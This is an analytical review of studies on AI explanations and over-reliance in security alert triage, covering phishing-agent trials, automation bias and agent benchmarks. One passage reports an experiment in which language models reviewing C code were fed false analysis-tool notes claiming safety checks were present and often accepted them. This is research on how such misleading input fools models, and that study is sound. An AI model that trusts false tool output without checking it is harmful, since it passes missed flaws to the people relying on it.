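In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave participants feedback after every answer. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks, with about 100 people in each condition. In two tasks, workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive. In the third, they answered logic questions from a law school admission test.

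They chose the examples so that the AI would be about as accurate as the participants. In earlier studies, the AI had usually been much more accurate. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with help from an AI and its explanations, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is that far ahead, anything that persuades people to agree with it raises their accuracy, even if it does nothing to help them recognise its mistakes. People using the AI were still less accurate than the AI alone, and such shortfalls are common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone.

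Bansal and colleagues found that people and an AI can do better together than either does alone. On beer reviews, participants were right 82% of the time alone and the AI 84%, but participants who saw the AI's verdict and its confidence reached 89%. Those shown the words behind the verdict highlighted reached 88%. On the other two tasks, explanations also didn't improve accuracy significantly over showing confidence alone. The researchers wrote some explanations by hand in case the automatic ones were poor, but these did no better.

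On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's verdict made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages don't show. On the book reviews, explanations instead improved people's accuracy on the AI's mistakes by about 5%, possibly because most of those mistakes were obvious to a human reader.

Crowd workers judging beer reviews do very different work from SOC analysts, but experts don't seem to gain more from explanations. In a reanalysis of expert dermatologists' decisions in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), advice with explanations was no better than advice without them. Combining the dermatologists' independent judgements with the AI's raised accuracy by 3 percentage points, and nobody had to interpret an explanation.

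The best overall estimate comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles. It measures effects in standard deviations, so tasks scored in different ways can be compared.

| Comparison | Effect on accuracy, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
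| Explained AI against AI alone, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Explained AI against AI alone, studies with low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

The gap between 0.52 and 0.09 shows how misleading it is to test explained AI only against no AI. An effect of 0.09 is also small in practice. In the beer task, accuracy among people who saw the verdict and confidence had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 would change accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

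No type of explanation was clearly better than the others. Feature attribution had an effect of 0.11, similar past cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, and the differences between them were not significant. Haag's estimates measure only accuracy, not whether explanations save time or help people learn. Results also varied between tasks, and a particular explanation could still be useful for a particular job even though the average effect is small.

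One theory is that an explanation helps when it tells people something about the case that they didn't know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) applies this idea to two earlier experiments. Explanations reliably improved people's detection of deceptive text, which most people are bad at. They helped little in judging whether a text was positive, where they contained hardly any information that readers couldn't get from the text themselves. The explanations given to the fraud analysts may also have told them little that they couldn't find themselves. If the theory is right, choosing which facts to show may matter more than explaining the score.

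### ContextBuddy: choosing what to show

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tests a tool that suggests which groups of features to use when investigating each new alert. Each alert in the main dataset has 83 features, most of them in groups such as packet counts, timing and payload sizes. The tool learns from past investigations which groups were useful for which alerts.

Thirteen people took part in the user study. Most knew something about computer networks, but only one had ever used an intrusion detection system. Each person sorted alerts into six classes, including harmless traffic, password guessing and cryptocurrency mining. They classified four alerts with all the features on screen, four with only the features ContextBuddy selected, and four while able to switch between the two views. In each set of four, an automatic classifier had got two alerts right, raised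 one false alarm and missed one attack.

The published percentages convert into the following numbers of correct answers:

| Type of alert | All features | Selected features | Free to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that the classifier caught | 11 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Harmless traffic that it passed | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| False alarm | 0 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Attack that it missed | 11 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
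| All alerts | 34 of 52 (65.4%) | 45 of 52 (86.5%) | 34 of 52 (65.4%) |
| Average time per alert | 187 seconds | 142 seconds | 183 seconds |

Singh and colleagues report a 21.1 percentage point improvement in accuracy and a 24% reduction in time. Both are large, and the accuracy gain was statistically significant. But that gain amounts to 11 more correct answers, seven of them on false alarms. The comparison between all and selected features included only two different false alarms, and in both the classifier was uncertain whether the traffic was password guessing or ordinary background traffic. With a different pair, the gain might have been much smaller.

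SHAP probably didn't cause the improvement, because participants also saw SHAP charts when they had all the features, and said they relied on them about as much as they did with the selected features. The selection of features changed, but so did the charts, because the software keeps a separate classifier for each combination of feature groups and explains that one. Participants may have done better because they had less to read, or because the charts for the smaller classifier were clearer. A study with four groups could separate these effects by showing all or selected features, each with and without SHAP.

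Participants always did the free-switching condition last, on its own set of four alerts, so its poor result could be due to tiredness or harder alerts. It could also mean that non-experts do worse when they can go back to the full list. That would be a problem in a SOC, where nobody would want to hide the other 70 features from an analyst.

Participants made far fewer mistakes with the selected features but trusted the explanations slightly less, rating their trust at 4.95 out of 7 compared with 5.23. A team that chose between the two screens by questionnaire might therefore have picked the worse one.

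Singh and colleagues also report gains for simulated analysts, which should be kept separate from the results for human analysts. They trained software agents to request groups of features and classify alerts, trained ContextBuddy to imitate those agents, and then paired the two. The agents' F1 score rose by 2.5% on one dataset and 9% on another. But the agents accepted any suggestion that made the classifier more confident, and unlike people, they couldn't misread a chart or lose patience, so the gains show only that the suggested features help a classifier. Because ContextBuddy was trained on these agents, it has also never learned from a real analyst's investigations.

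### Four styles of explanation

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared ways of presenting an explanation. The 24 participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in security. They labelled simulated alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives, with a recommendation from an AI and one of four kinds of explanation:

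- A confidence display used bars and shading to show how likely the AI's answer was.
- A written rationale gave the observation, the reasoning and the conclusion in two or three sentences.
- A counterfactual might say that the alert would have had a lower priority if the sender's address had not been on a list of known threats. Some had sliders for trying out other values.
- A hybrid showed the confidence bar and let the participant open a written rationale underneath.

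| | Confidence | Rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust (0 to 100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first answer | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The hybrid looks like the best choice because it was the most accurate and took less work than the counterfactuals, but it beat them by only about four correct answers out of 96, a difference that was not statistically significant. The written rationale was the fastest style, but Rajhans notes that novices sometimes accepted it uncritically.

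The 17-point gap between the confidence display and the hybrid is much harder to reconcile with other research. Bansal and colleagues also added explanations to a verdict with a confidence score, and found no benefit even though their study had about four times as many people in each condition. The results may differ because there is more to explain in a security alert than in a beer review like those in their study. There are also several reasons to be cautious about the size of the gap.

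Each participant did only four tasks per style, so one lucky guess raised their score by 25 percentage points. Rajhans rotated the order of the styles but doesn't say whether the alerts rotated too. If each style had its own four alerts, some sets may have been easier. The alerts can't have been very demanding, since participants needed about 20 seconds for each, while analysts in the university SOC took many minutes over a ticket.

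More importantly, the report doesn't give the accuracy of the AI's recommendations. If most of them were right, the most persuasive style would produce the most correct answers, as with the fake hotel reviews. Rajhans's "trust calibration" measure doesn't show whether this happened, because it only rates how much people trusted the AI.

The study also had no condition without an explanation, so it can rank the four styles but can't show that any of them is better than a recommendation alone. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, so someone who doesn't work for a vendor should repeat the experiment. That affiliation is no reason to dismiss the results, and the paper itself calls its design advice preliminary.

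The low score for confidence displays may have a simpler remedy than a longer explanation. A percentage doesn't tell an analyst how sure is sure enough. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose showing a threshold based on the cost of each mistake:

$$t^*=\frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}}+C_{\text{missed attack}}}$$

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, so an analyst should escalate any alert with more than about a 9% chance of being an attack. Many people would probably close an alert marked "30%", even though that is well above the threshold. The evidence for this display so far comes from a simulation that used fixed rules in place of analysts, so nobody knows how people would respond to it.

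### Testing a whole product

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) had 148 participants, more than the other security studies. The Alliance, an industry association, ran the study with Dropzone AI, which sells an AI agent for investigating alerts. Analysts worked through simulated investigations with or without the agent. Those who had it finished 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate.

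That comparison is the right one for a company deciding whether to buy the product, although the company would want to see the result repeated without the vendor's involvement. It does not show whether the explanations helped, because no group used the product with them switched off. Participants also liked the product, and 94% said their view of AI in security had improved. But the fraud analysts also became more confident, and their decisions did not improve.

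The table sets the main studies side by side.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Outcome | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | 3 professional fraud analysts, 500 purchases per condition | No AI, score alone, score with real or placebo explanations | The score saved time; explanations added no measurable benefit and two of them slowed analysts | The separate effect of explanations in real work, but only if it is large |
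| Bansal and colleagues | 1,626 crowd workers recruited | No AI, verdict with confidence, verdict with confidence and explanation | Confidence helped; explanations added nothing significant | The separate effect of explanations on everyday tasks |
| Haag | 7,706 people in studies of explained against plain AI | Explained AI against AI alone | 0.09 standard deviations, or 0.05 in the soundest studies | The average effect on accuracy across many tasks, few of them like triage |
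| Singh and colleagues | 13 people, one with experience of intrusion detection | All features against selected features, both with SHAP | 65.4% against 86.5% correct, and 24% less time | That selecting features may help non-experts; nothing about SHAP |
| Rajhans | 12 analysts and 12 students | Four styles of explanation | 65% to 82% correct | A tentative ranking of styles, with no plain verdict to compare them with |
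| Cloud Security Alliance | 148 people | A commercial product against no product | 45% to 61% faster, 22% to 29% more accurate | The effect of the whole product in simulated cases |

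## What happens when the AI is wrong and the analyst believes it?

The best evidence on how security analysts respond to an AI's mistakes comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), in which a Microsoft employee reports an experiment with the company's own Phishing Triage Agent. The agent handles reported emails much as the one in the health-plan example did.

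### A trial with planted mistakes

Microsoft recruited 167 security analysts from outside the company and asked each to label 25 emails as malicious or not. The emails came from a pool of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which experts judged 11 malicious. For each email, the analyst could open a folder with screenshots, the message's text, its links and harmless versions of its attachments. Pay depended on speed and accuracy. A right answer was worth four points if the email was malicious and one point if it was harmless.

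Bono divided the analysts at random into three groups:

- 52 worked without the agent and received their emails in random order.
- 59 received the emails that the agent considered malicious first, but nobody told them that an AI had sorted the queue.
- 56 received the same ordering, and also saw the agent's verdict on the screen and could read its reasons in a text file.

The agent had labelled all 93 emails correctly, which left no mistakes to study, so Bono gave five harmless emails a "malicious" verdict and ten malicious emails a "not malicious" verdict. Each wrong verdict came with a plausible reason taken from the agent's verdict on another email. For example, a phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365 could come with the reason the agent had given for clearing a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Every queue contained one planted mistake of each kind, plus four malicious and 19 harmless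 emails with correct verdicts. Microsoft told the third group that "malicious" verdicts were right about 80% of the time and "not malicious" verdicts about 95%, which was true of their queues.

### Where the gain came from

The analysts in the trial judged the whole queue. Because the product normally closes the emails it considers harmless, Bono also calculated how they would have done if they had seen only the flagged ones. Analysts with the agent would have found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without it, assuming that 12% of the emails are malicious and the agent makes no mistakes. If 20% are malicious and the agent errs as often as it did in the queues, the figure is 3.1 times.

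Bono attributes about 83% of the gain to the shorter, prioritised queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations together, based on a comparison of the second and third groups. The trial can't separate the effect of the verdicts from that of the explanations, because everyone who saw the verdicts also had the explanations. Bono doesn't report how many people opened the text file. The third group had also learned how accurate the agent was, which could have helped them even if the explanations were useless.

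The measure itself also needs care. For analysts who review only flagged emails, Bono calculates the number of attacks found per minute as

$$\rho=\frac{\pi\,\alpha}{\pi\,T_1+(1-\pi)\,T_0}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of the agent's alarms that are right, $\alpha$ is the share of those that the analyst confirms, and $T_1$ and $T_0$ are the average times spent on right and wrong alarms. The formula does not include the share of attacks that the agent catches, so an agent that flagged only one attack in ten would score as well as one that flagged them all if their alarms were right equally often.

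### What the mistakes did

| Email and agent's verdict | What the table counts | No agent | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | Analysts who called it malicious | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | Analysts who called it harmless | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | Analysts who called it malicious | 48% | 54% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | Analysts who called it harmless | 17% | 46% |

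The last row is worrying because a false "not malicious" verdict nearly tripled the share of analysts who missed the attack. Each analyst saw one wrongly cleared email, so the percentages correspond to 9 of 52 people without the agent and 26 of 56 with it.

False "malicious" verdicts made no significant difference. Analysts with the agent also spent more time on malicious emails, averaging 2.8 minutes compared with 1.9 for those without it. (The published table labels these times as seconds, but two seconds is too short to open a folder of evidence and judge an email.) Bono concludes that analysts don't simply accept the agent's alarms without checking them.

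That conclusion is plausible. The trial provides good evidence that wrong reassurances do harm, but its evidence that wrong alarms don't is much weaker, because each person saw only one wrong alarm and the trial could easily have missed an effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 13 points fewer false alarms to 24 points more. The unaided analysts also misjudged about half of these emails, which suggests that the emails looked suspicious to begin with. Even the gap between the 29-point effect of a wrong reassurance and the 6-point effect of a wrong alarm falls just short of statistical significance if the two comparisons are treated as independent.

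The order of the emails may also account for part of the 29 points. Analysts in the third group always saw the wrongly cleared email after the first five, when they had already seen most of the malicious ones and may have come to expect harmless mail. The second group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, but Bono doesn't report its miss rate, which would show how much the order mattered.

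Trusting the agent when it cleared an email mostly helped, since most of the emails it cleared were safe. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts wrongly flagged 14% of those safe emails, compared with 35% for analysts without the agent.

### An illustration with 120 malicious emails

Suppose that employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, and that the agent flags 120 emails, of which 96 are malicious and 24 harmless. It therefore catches 80% of the attacks, as in the trial's queues. Applying the trial's rates gives the following estimates for three ways of working:

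| | Attacks found | Attacks missed | Harmless emails called malicious | Analysts' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts work without the agent | 99 | 21 | 311 | 39 hours |
| Analysts see verdicts on the whole queue | 97 | 23 | 133 | 32 hours |
| Analysts review only what the agent flags | 84 | 36 | 13 | About 7 hours |

Unaided analysts find 82% (79) of the 96 attacks that the agent would have caught and 83% (20) of the 24 that it would have missed. Analysts who see the agent's verdicts on the whole queue find 84 of the first group but only 13 of the second. Those who review only the flagged emails find the same 84 and never see the other 24. The times for the first two cases come from the average minutes per email. The time for the third comes from Bono's estimate that analysts in these conditions find about five times as many attacks per minute as unaided analysts do.

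Showing analysts the agent's verdicts on the whole queue barely changes how many attacks they find, but it changes which ones. They confirm more of the attacks the agent catches and fewer of those it misses. A SOC that tracked only the total would not see this problem, which is a good reason to look at the two groups separately.

Closing the cleared emails automatically saves another 25 hours but misses 13 attacks that analysts would have caught, or roughly one for every two hours saved. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the SOC. A single stolen password can cost far more than two hours of an analyst's time, but the analyst might find more attacks by spending those hours on other alerts. Analysts who read every email would also raise about 120 extra false alarms while finding those 13 attacks.

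These estimates are rough. The planted mistakes came from emails that the agent had originally recognised as malicious. The emails it really misses are probably harder to spot, so unaided analysts might catch fewer than 20 of the 24. Elsewhere in the paper, Bono reports that unaided analysts found 79% of attacks overall, which would be 95 of the 120 instead of 99.

### The case for closing harmless emails automatically

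Bono argues that the product should keep closing the emails it classifies as harmless. Analysts who see those verdicts mostly agree with them, including the wrong ones, so having analysts read these emails adds little protection. Their time is more useful on the emails that the agent flags. Bono also found that analysts who reviewed only the flagged emails and analysts who worked without the agent did not differ significantly in the share of attacks they found, and concludes that the agent raises productivity without reducing protection.

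A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. Bono planned to test whether the share of attacks found would stay within a narrow band, such as three percentage points either way. With the agent's planted error rate, the average share fell from 79% to 70%, a drop of nine points, or four after adjusting for the analysts' experience. Judging by the reported p-value, the adjusted figure is compatible with anything from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 8. If the agent catches every attack, as it did on the original 93 emails, analysts can close the emails it doesn't flag without missing any attacks. But Microsoft measured its recall on large samples at closer to 80%.

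The argument also has a gap, because the evidence supports hiding the verdict as much as hiding the email. Analysts added little on the cleared emails because they had seen the verdicts, whereas the group without the agent caught 83% of the same attacks. At the trial's rates, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts on flagged emails and judged the others unaided would find 104 of the 120 attacks, more than in any of the three arrangements above. They would need about 42 hours and raise about 300 false alarms. This would be hard to arrange. Analysts would soon realise that an email without a verdict was one the agent had cleared, so the SOC would have to hide some of the "malicious" verdicts too.

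### Why a wrong reassurance is harder to catch

A false alarm usually gives the analyst something to check. If the agent claims that a link leads to a fake login page, the analyst can examine the page and find that it is genuine. When the agent misses a threat, it typically reports that it found nothing suspicious, and the analyst can refute that only by thinking of something the agent overlooked.

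A benign verdict also requires no action from the analyst. In the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, all the recommendations that analysts deleted came from uncertain or malicious reports. The benign reports had recommended no action. An unnecessary recommendation to disconnect someone's computer would probably prompt an analyst to reread the evidence, but a recommendation to do nothing gives them no reason to do so.

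The analysts in Microsoft's trial knew that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were right, so an email with that verdict had a 5% chance of being malicious. A correct answer earned four points on a malicious email and one on a harmless email, which made calling an email malicious the better choice only if the chance was above 20%. An analyst who found nothing new was therefore right to agree with the agent. Some of the missed attacks may have come from a sensible judgement about how much checking was worthwhile, and telling analysts to be more careful wouldn't change that judgement.

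An experiment on language models helps distinguish failing to look from failing to find. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) asked models from four vendors to judge whether C and C++ functions contained a security flaw. The models also received notes from a code analysis program. Some notes falsely claimed that a safety check was present, and others that one was missing. False claims that a check was present lowered the share of flawed functions that models detected by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False claims that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, and sometimes raised it, because the model looked for the check and found it.

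The model deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate step to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could usually recognise a false assurance but hadn't checked before being asked. False assurances were still slightly harder to refute. On 57 pairs of functions, the model refuted every false alarm in 48 cases but every false assurance in only 36.

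This result comes from models rather than people, but it also matters directly for analysts. When a lookup service wrongly reports that something is clean, an LLM agent that accepts the report without checking it can pass the error on to an analyst, who may accept it for the same reason.

The asymmetry isn't universal. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists chest X-rays along with results from a supposed AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the AI called a cancer case normal, the radiologists' miss rate rose from 2.7% to 33%. When it called a healthy case abnormal, their false alarm rate rose from 51.4% to 86%, an increase at least as large in percentage points. The radiologists were deciding whether to order another scan, so agreeing with an alarm may have seemed the safe choice. The analysis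 covered only five radiologists and 12 wrong results, so the percentages are uncertain.

Experience helps protect people from wrong AI suggestions, but not always fully. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms reduced the number of scans that inexperienced readers considered unremarkable from 19 of 30 to 7, while the number for very experienced readers stayed at 19. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of very experienced radiologists from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced ones from 79.7% to 19.8%. Reserving AI tools for senior analysts, as the university's SOC did, may therefore reduce the problem but is unlikely to remove it.

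### Deciding before seeing the verdict

One remedy is to make people think about the case before the AI influences them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this with 199 crowd workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a substitute for it. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others either answered first and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds, or saw the suggestion only if they asked for it.

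When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately accepted it 64% of the time. With the three delaying designs, this fell to 48%, and the share of correct answers rose from 8% to 27%. But people who had no AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions, so the delaying designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Over all the questions, including those where the AI was right, people were no more accurate with the delaying designs than when they saw the suggestion immediately. The three designs also didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is best. People also tended to do worst when the AI was wrong with the designs they liked and trusted most.

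Crowd workers have little reason to check an AI carefully. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of over-reliance in studies where experts did a task from their own work. But Microsoft's participants were professionals doing a familiar task, and nearly half accepted the incorrect reassurance.

Specialists who decide before seeing an AI's answer can still change a right answer to a wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts examined tissue samples and recorded their own estimates before they saw an AI's. In 67 of 560 assessments, they then moved to the AI's side of a clinically important threshold, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a correct judgement in 38. Those 38 are about 7% of all assessments, but the rate must be higher among the cases where the AI's advice was wrong. Time pressure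 didn't make these reversals more common, though it seemed to make the errors larger.

None of these experiments involved security analysts. In a SOC, deciding first would also lose most of the time the agent saves, because an analyst would have to investigate every email the agent could have closed. Deciding first makes more sense for a small share of cases where a miss would be especially harmful, such as emails to staff who can approve payments.

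### Explanations that are cheap to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people decide, perhaps without noticing, whether checking an AI is worth the effort. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, they may as well accept the answer. The researchers tested this with 731 crowd workers, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which passed through a wall whenever the suggested exit was wrong.

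On small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference. On the largest, which were hard to solve alone, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the suggested exit. Written directions for the same path, such as "left, up, right", didn't help because they took a lot of effort to follow. When the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people in that condition accepted a wrong answer. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced over-reliance, as the theory predicts.

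This is encouraging, but the AI's mistake in the maze task was always visible in its explanation. In Microsoft's phishing trial, by contrast, Bono made sure that the false reasons did not obviously conflict with the emails, so reading more carefully would not have exposed the mistake. The justifications an AI gives in practice can be just as consistent with a well-made phishing email.

An agent could make its reassurances easier to check by replacing "no suspicious signs" with specific claims. For the health-plan email, it could show the sender's address directly above the one the benefits provider used in earlier messages. An analyst would then have a good chance of noticing that the domains differed. If the agent had no earlier message to compare, the empty space would also be useful information.

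Making an AI's alarms easier to check might also help people notice when it wrongly clears something. Bernstein and colleagues found that radiologists missed 33% of the cancers that a supposed AI had wrongly cleared, but 20.7% when it drew a box around each area it found suspicious. The wrongly cleared cancers had no box, but the team suggests that the boxes saved effort on the flagged X-rays and left more for the others. However, the radiologists always saw the boxes in their last session, so practice with the same X-rays could also explain the improvement.

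Security analysts have tried explanations like these, such as the screenshots in the university SOC, but not in a test of over-reliance. One participant in Rajhans's study called counterfactuals "the clearest way" to test whether the AI's logic matched their own, but that study didn't measure over-reliance either.

### Showing the evidence against the verdict

An agent that clears an email could also show the analyst any evidence that the email might be malicious. Microsoft's agent already does this to some extent. In one example that Bono reproduces, its output includes two such facts, that the sender had never written before and that the domain's reputation was unknown, followed by the statement that "these factors alone do not indicate maliciousness". The analyst therefore gets the evidence together with a reason to ignore it. Listing the two facts separately, without the dismissal, would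 let the analyst decide how much they matter.

Displaying a contradiction may not be enough. Liu and Gao tried printing the relevant line of code beside each note, and the model still accepted false assurances that the line contradicted. Asking the model to treat assurances as unverified seemed to work at first but failed on new examples. A separate step that checked every claim and listed the refuted ones did better. On 300 new pairs of functions, it raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on flawed functions with false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model's accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, but the increase was not significant. Leaving out the refuted claims helped less than showing them as refuted.

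The same arrangement could work for people. A second agent would check the first agent's reasons against the original email and logs, and the analyst would see which claims had failed. This check would not find evidence that neither agent had looked for.

ContextBuddy, the tool tested by Singh and colleagues, shows the user evidence for and against each possible type of traffic but doesn't recommend an answer. Participants saw evidence in this form in every condition, so the experiment can't show whether it reduced over-reliance. None of the participants were SOC analysts. Rajhans also recommends showing counter-evidence, but didn't test it as a separate feature.

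### Planting test cases

A SOC could measure how often its analysts accept a false "not malicious" verdict by routinely slipping old phishing emails with that verdict into the queue, as Bono did once. About 40 emails with the verdict shown and 40 with it hidden would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in Microsoft's trial. Telling analysts afterwards which emails they missed might also make them check more, since their mistakes would no longer go unnoticed.

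That second benefit is a guess, because Bono planted mistakes to measure over-reliance, not to reduce it, and gave the analysts no feedback during the task. In practice, analysts may learn to recognise the test emails. Too many test emails would also make attacks seem more common than they are and could lead to more false alarms. If the agent closes cleared emails automatically, no analyst will see the test emails, and the SOC can only use them to test the agent.

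How the SOC records analysts' disagreements with the AI could also matter. Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists in one session that the AI's results would be kept on file and in another that they would be deleted. The radiologists raised slightly more false alarms on the wrongly flagged X-rays when the results were kept (86% against 80.5%), perhaps because people don't like to be on record overruling a machine that might be right. Planted cases would give analysts some credit for correctly overruling the AI.

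Practitioners rank over-reliance above the other risks of language models, and Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment to test safeguards against it. Senior and junior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model, while the researchers varied whether the model showed its reasoning, sources or confidence. Such an experiment should deliberately include both false alarms and false reassurances, as well as a group that sees only the verdicts, to test whether explanations help analysts reject a false reassurance or make them more likely to accept it.

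## Where does the human belong when AI agents investigate alerts?

The phishing agent in Microsoft's trial judged one message at a time, and an analyst could check the verdict by rereading the message. Newer agents search an organisation's logs before they decide, so the analyst has to check both whether the agent looked in the right places and whether it drew the right conclusion from what it found.

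### How an agent investigates an alert

Suppose a detector reports "suspicious behaviour" on a web server and gives no further details. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, tested a workflow on an alert like this. It splits the investigation between ordinary software and three separate calls to a language model:

1. The software runs a fixed overview query, which counts the events around the time of the alert and lists the most frequent warnings and network addresses.
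2. The first model call reads the alert and the overview and decides which kinds of attack to look for, such as repeated password guessing. It picks up to four prepared queries, can write one of its own, and chooses keywords to search for in the text logs.
3. The software runs the searches, and the second model call summarises the results.
4. The third model call reads the summary and answers "malicious", "benign", "uncertain" or "requires further investigation". The last answer starts one more round of searches.

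The models' verdicts were significantly more accurate with the workflow than without it, although the test used only one invented alert and two half-hour sets of logs.

The agent can go wrong at any of these steps. It may look for the wrong kind of attack, search the wrong hour, or leave the decisive log line out of the summary. The third call doesn't receive the logs, so it can't detect an omission, and neither can an analyst who reads only the finished report. To check the investigation, the analyst needs the list of searches with their exact settings and results, including the searches that failed or found nothing.

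Other designs divide the work by type of alert. In *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), built by a university team with the vendor Fluency Security, one agent assigns the alert to one or more of seven standard procedures, others gather the evidence, and the last writes the report. If any procedure recommends escalation, the whole alert goes to an analyst. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't help if the first agent picks the wrong procedures. CORTEX had a reported false positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent, but took about two and a half minutes per alert instead of 45 seconds. The main results don't include the share of real attacks it escalated.

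### What agents missed in three tests from 2026

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) present ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark in which agents start from an alert and have to search for the evidence themselves. They built it from four days of recorded network activity and gave agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. They first tried five common ways of organising an agent, all using GPT-4.1. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%.

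The agents often treated an unsuccessful search as a sign that nothing was wrong. One design, which chooses each query after seeing the last result, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Asking an agent to review its own work didn't help. One design that did this corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

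Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the reasoning among three roles. The strategist gathers evidence and commits to a thesis about the alert. The adversary challenges that thesis after seeing the evidence but not the strategist's reasoning. The judge decides or requests more evidence, and can close an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless cause or the search was thorough enough. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

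However, the separate review found none of those extra attacks. The judge overturned 31 theses, all of them false alarms. On a smaller set of alerts, the strategist working alone found 50 of 54 attacks, as many as the full system, but raised five false alarms instead of one. The fall in missed attacks therefore came from how the strategist investigates. It is instructed to treat a search that returns nothing as inconclusive, and AIDA made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one. The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording.

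The benchmark also covers a narrower range of attacks than its size suggests. Two detection rules for web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A script that escalated alerts from those two rules and closed all others would have found 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA on both counts. The agents didn't have this information, but the 3.1% still mostly measures whether they can recognise one kind of noisy web scan. AIDA did find 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second recording with more varied attacks.

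SIR-Bench covers attacks on cloud accounts. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026), in *SIR-Bench*, work at Amazon Web Services and tested the company's own agent on 794 cases that replay patterns from real incidents. The agent detected 97.1% of the true incidents and rejected 73.4% of the false ones. (The results for each attack type imply about 100 false alarms instead of the reported 85, which would lower the rejection rate to 69%.)

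They compare this with human analysts who detect 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms, but the comparison can't show that the agent is better than people. The only source they give for these figures is "SOC operational data", with no sample size or method, and the analysts didn't work on the benchmark's cases. A SOC's records are also a poor source for a detection rate because they leave out attacks that everyone missed.

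An agent can also reach a correct verdict without completing the investigation. Security engineers had listed the facts that a good investigation should uncover beyond the alert. The agent found 41.9% of these by the headline figure, or about 34% going by the figures for separate attack types. An analyst who had to contain the attack would still have much of the work to do.

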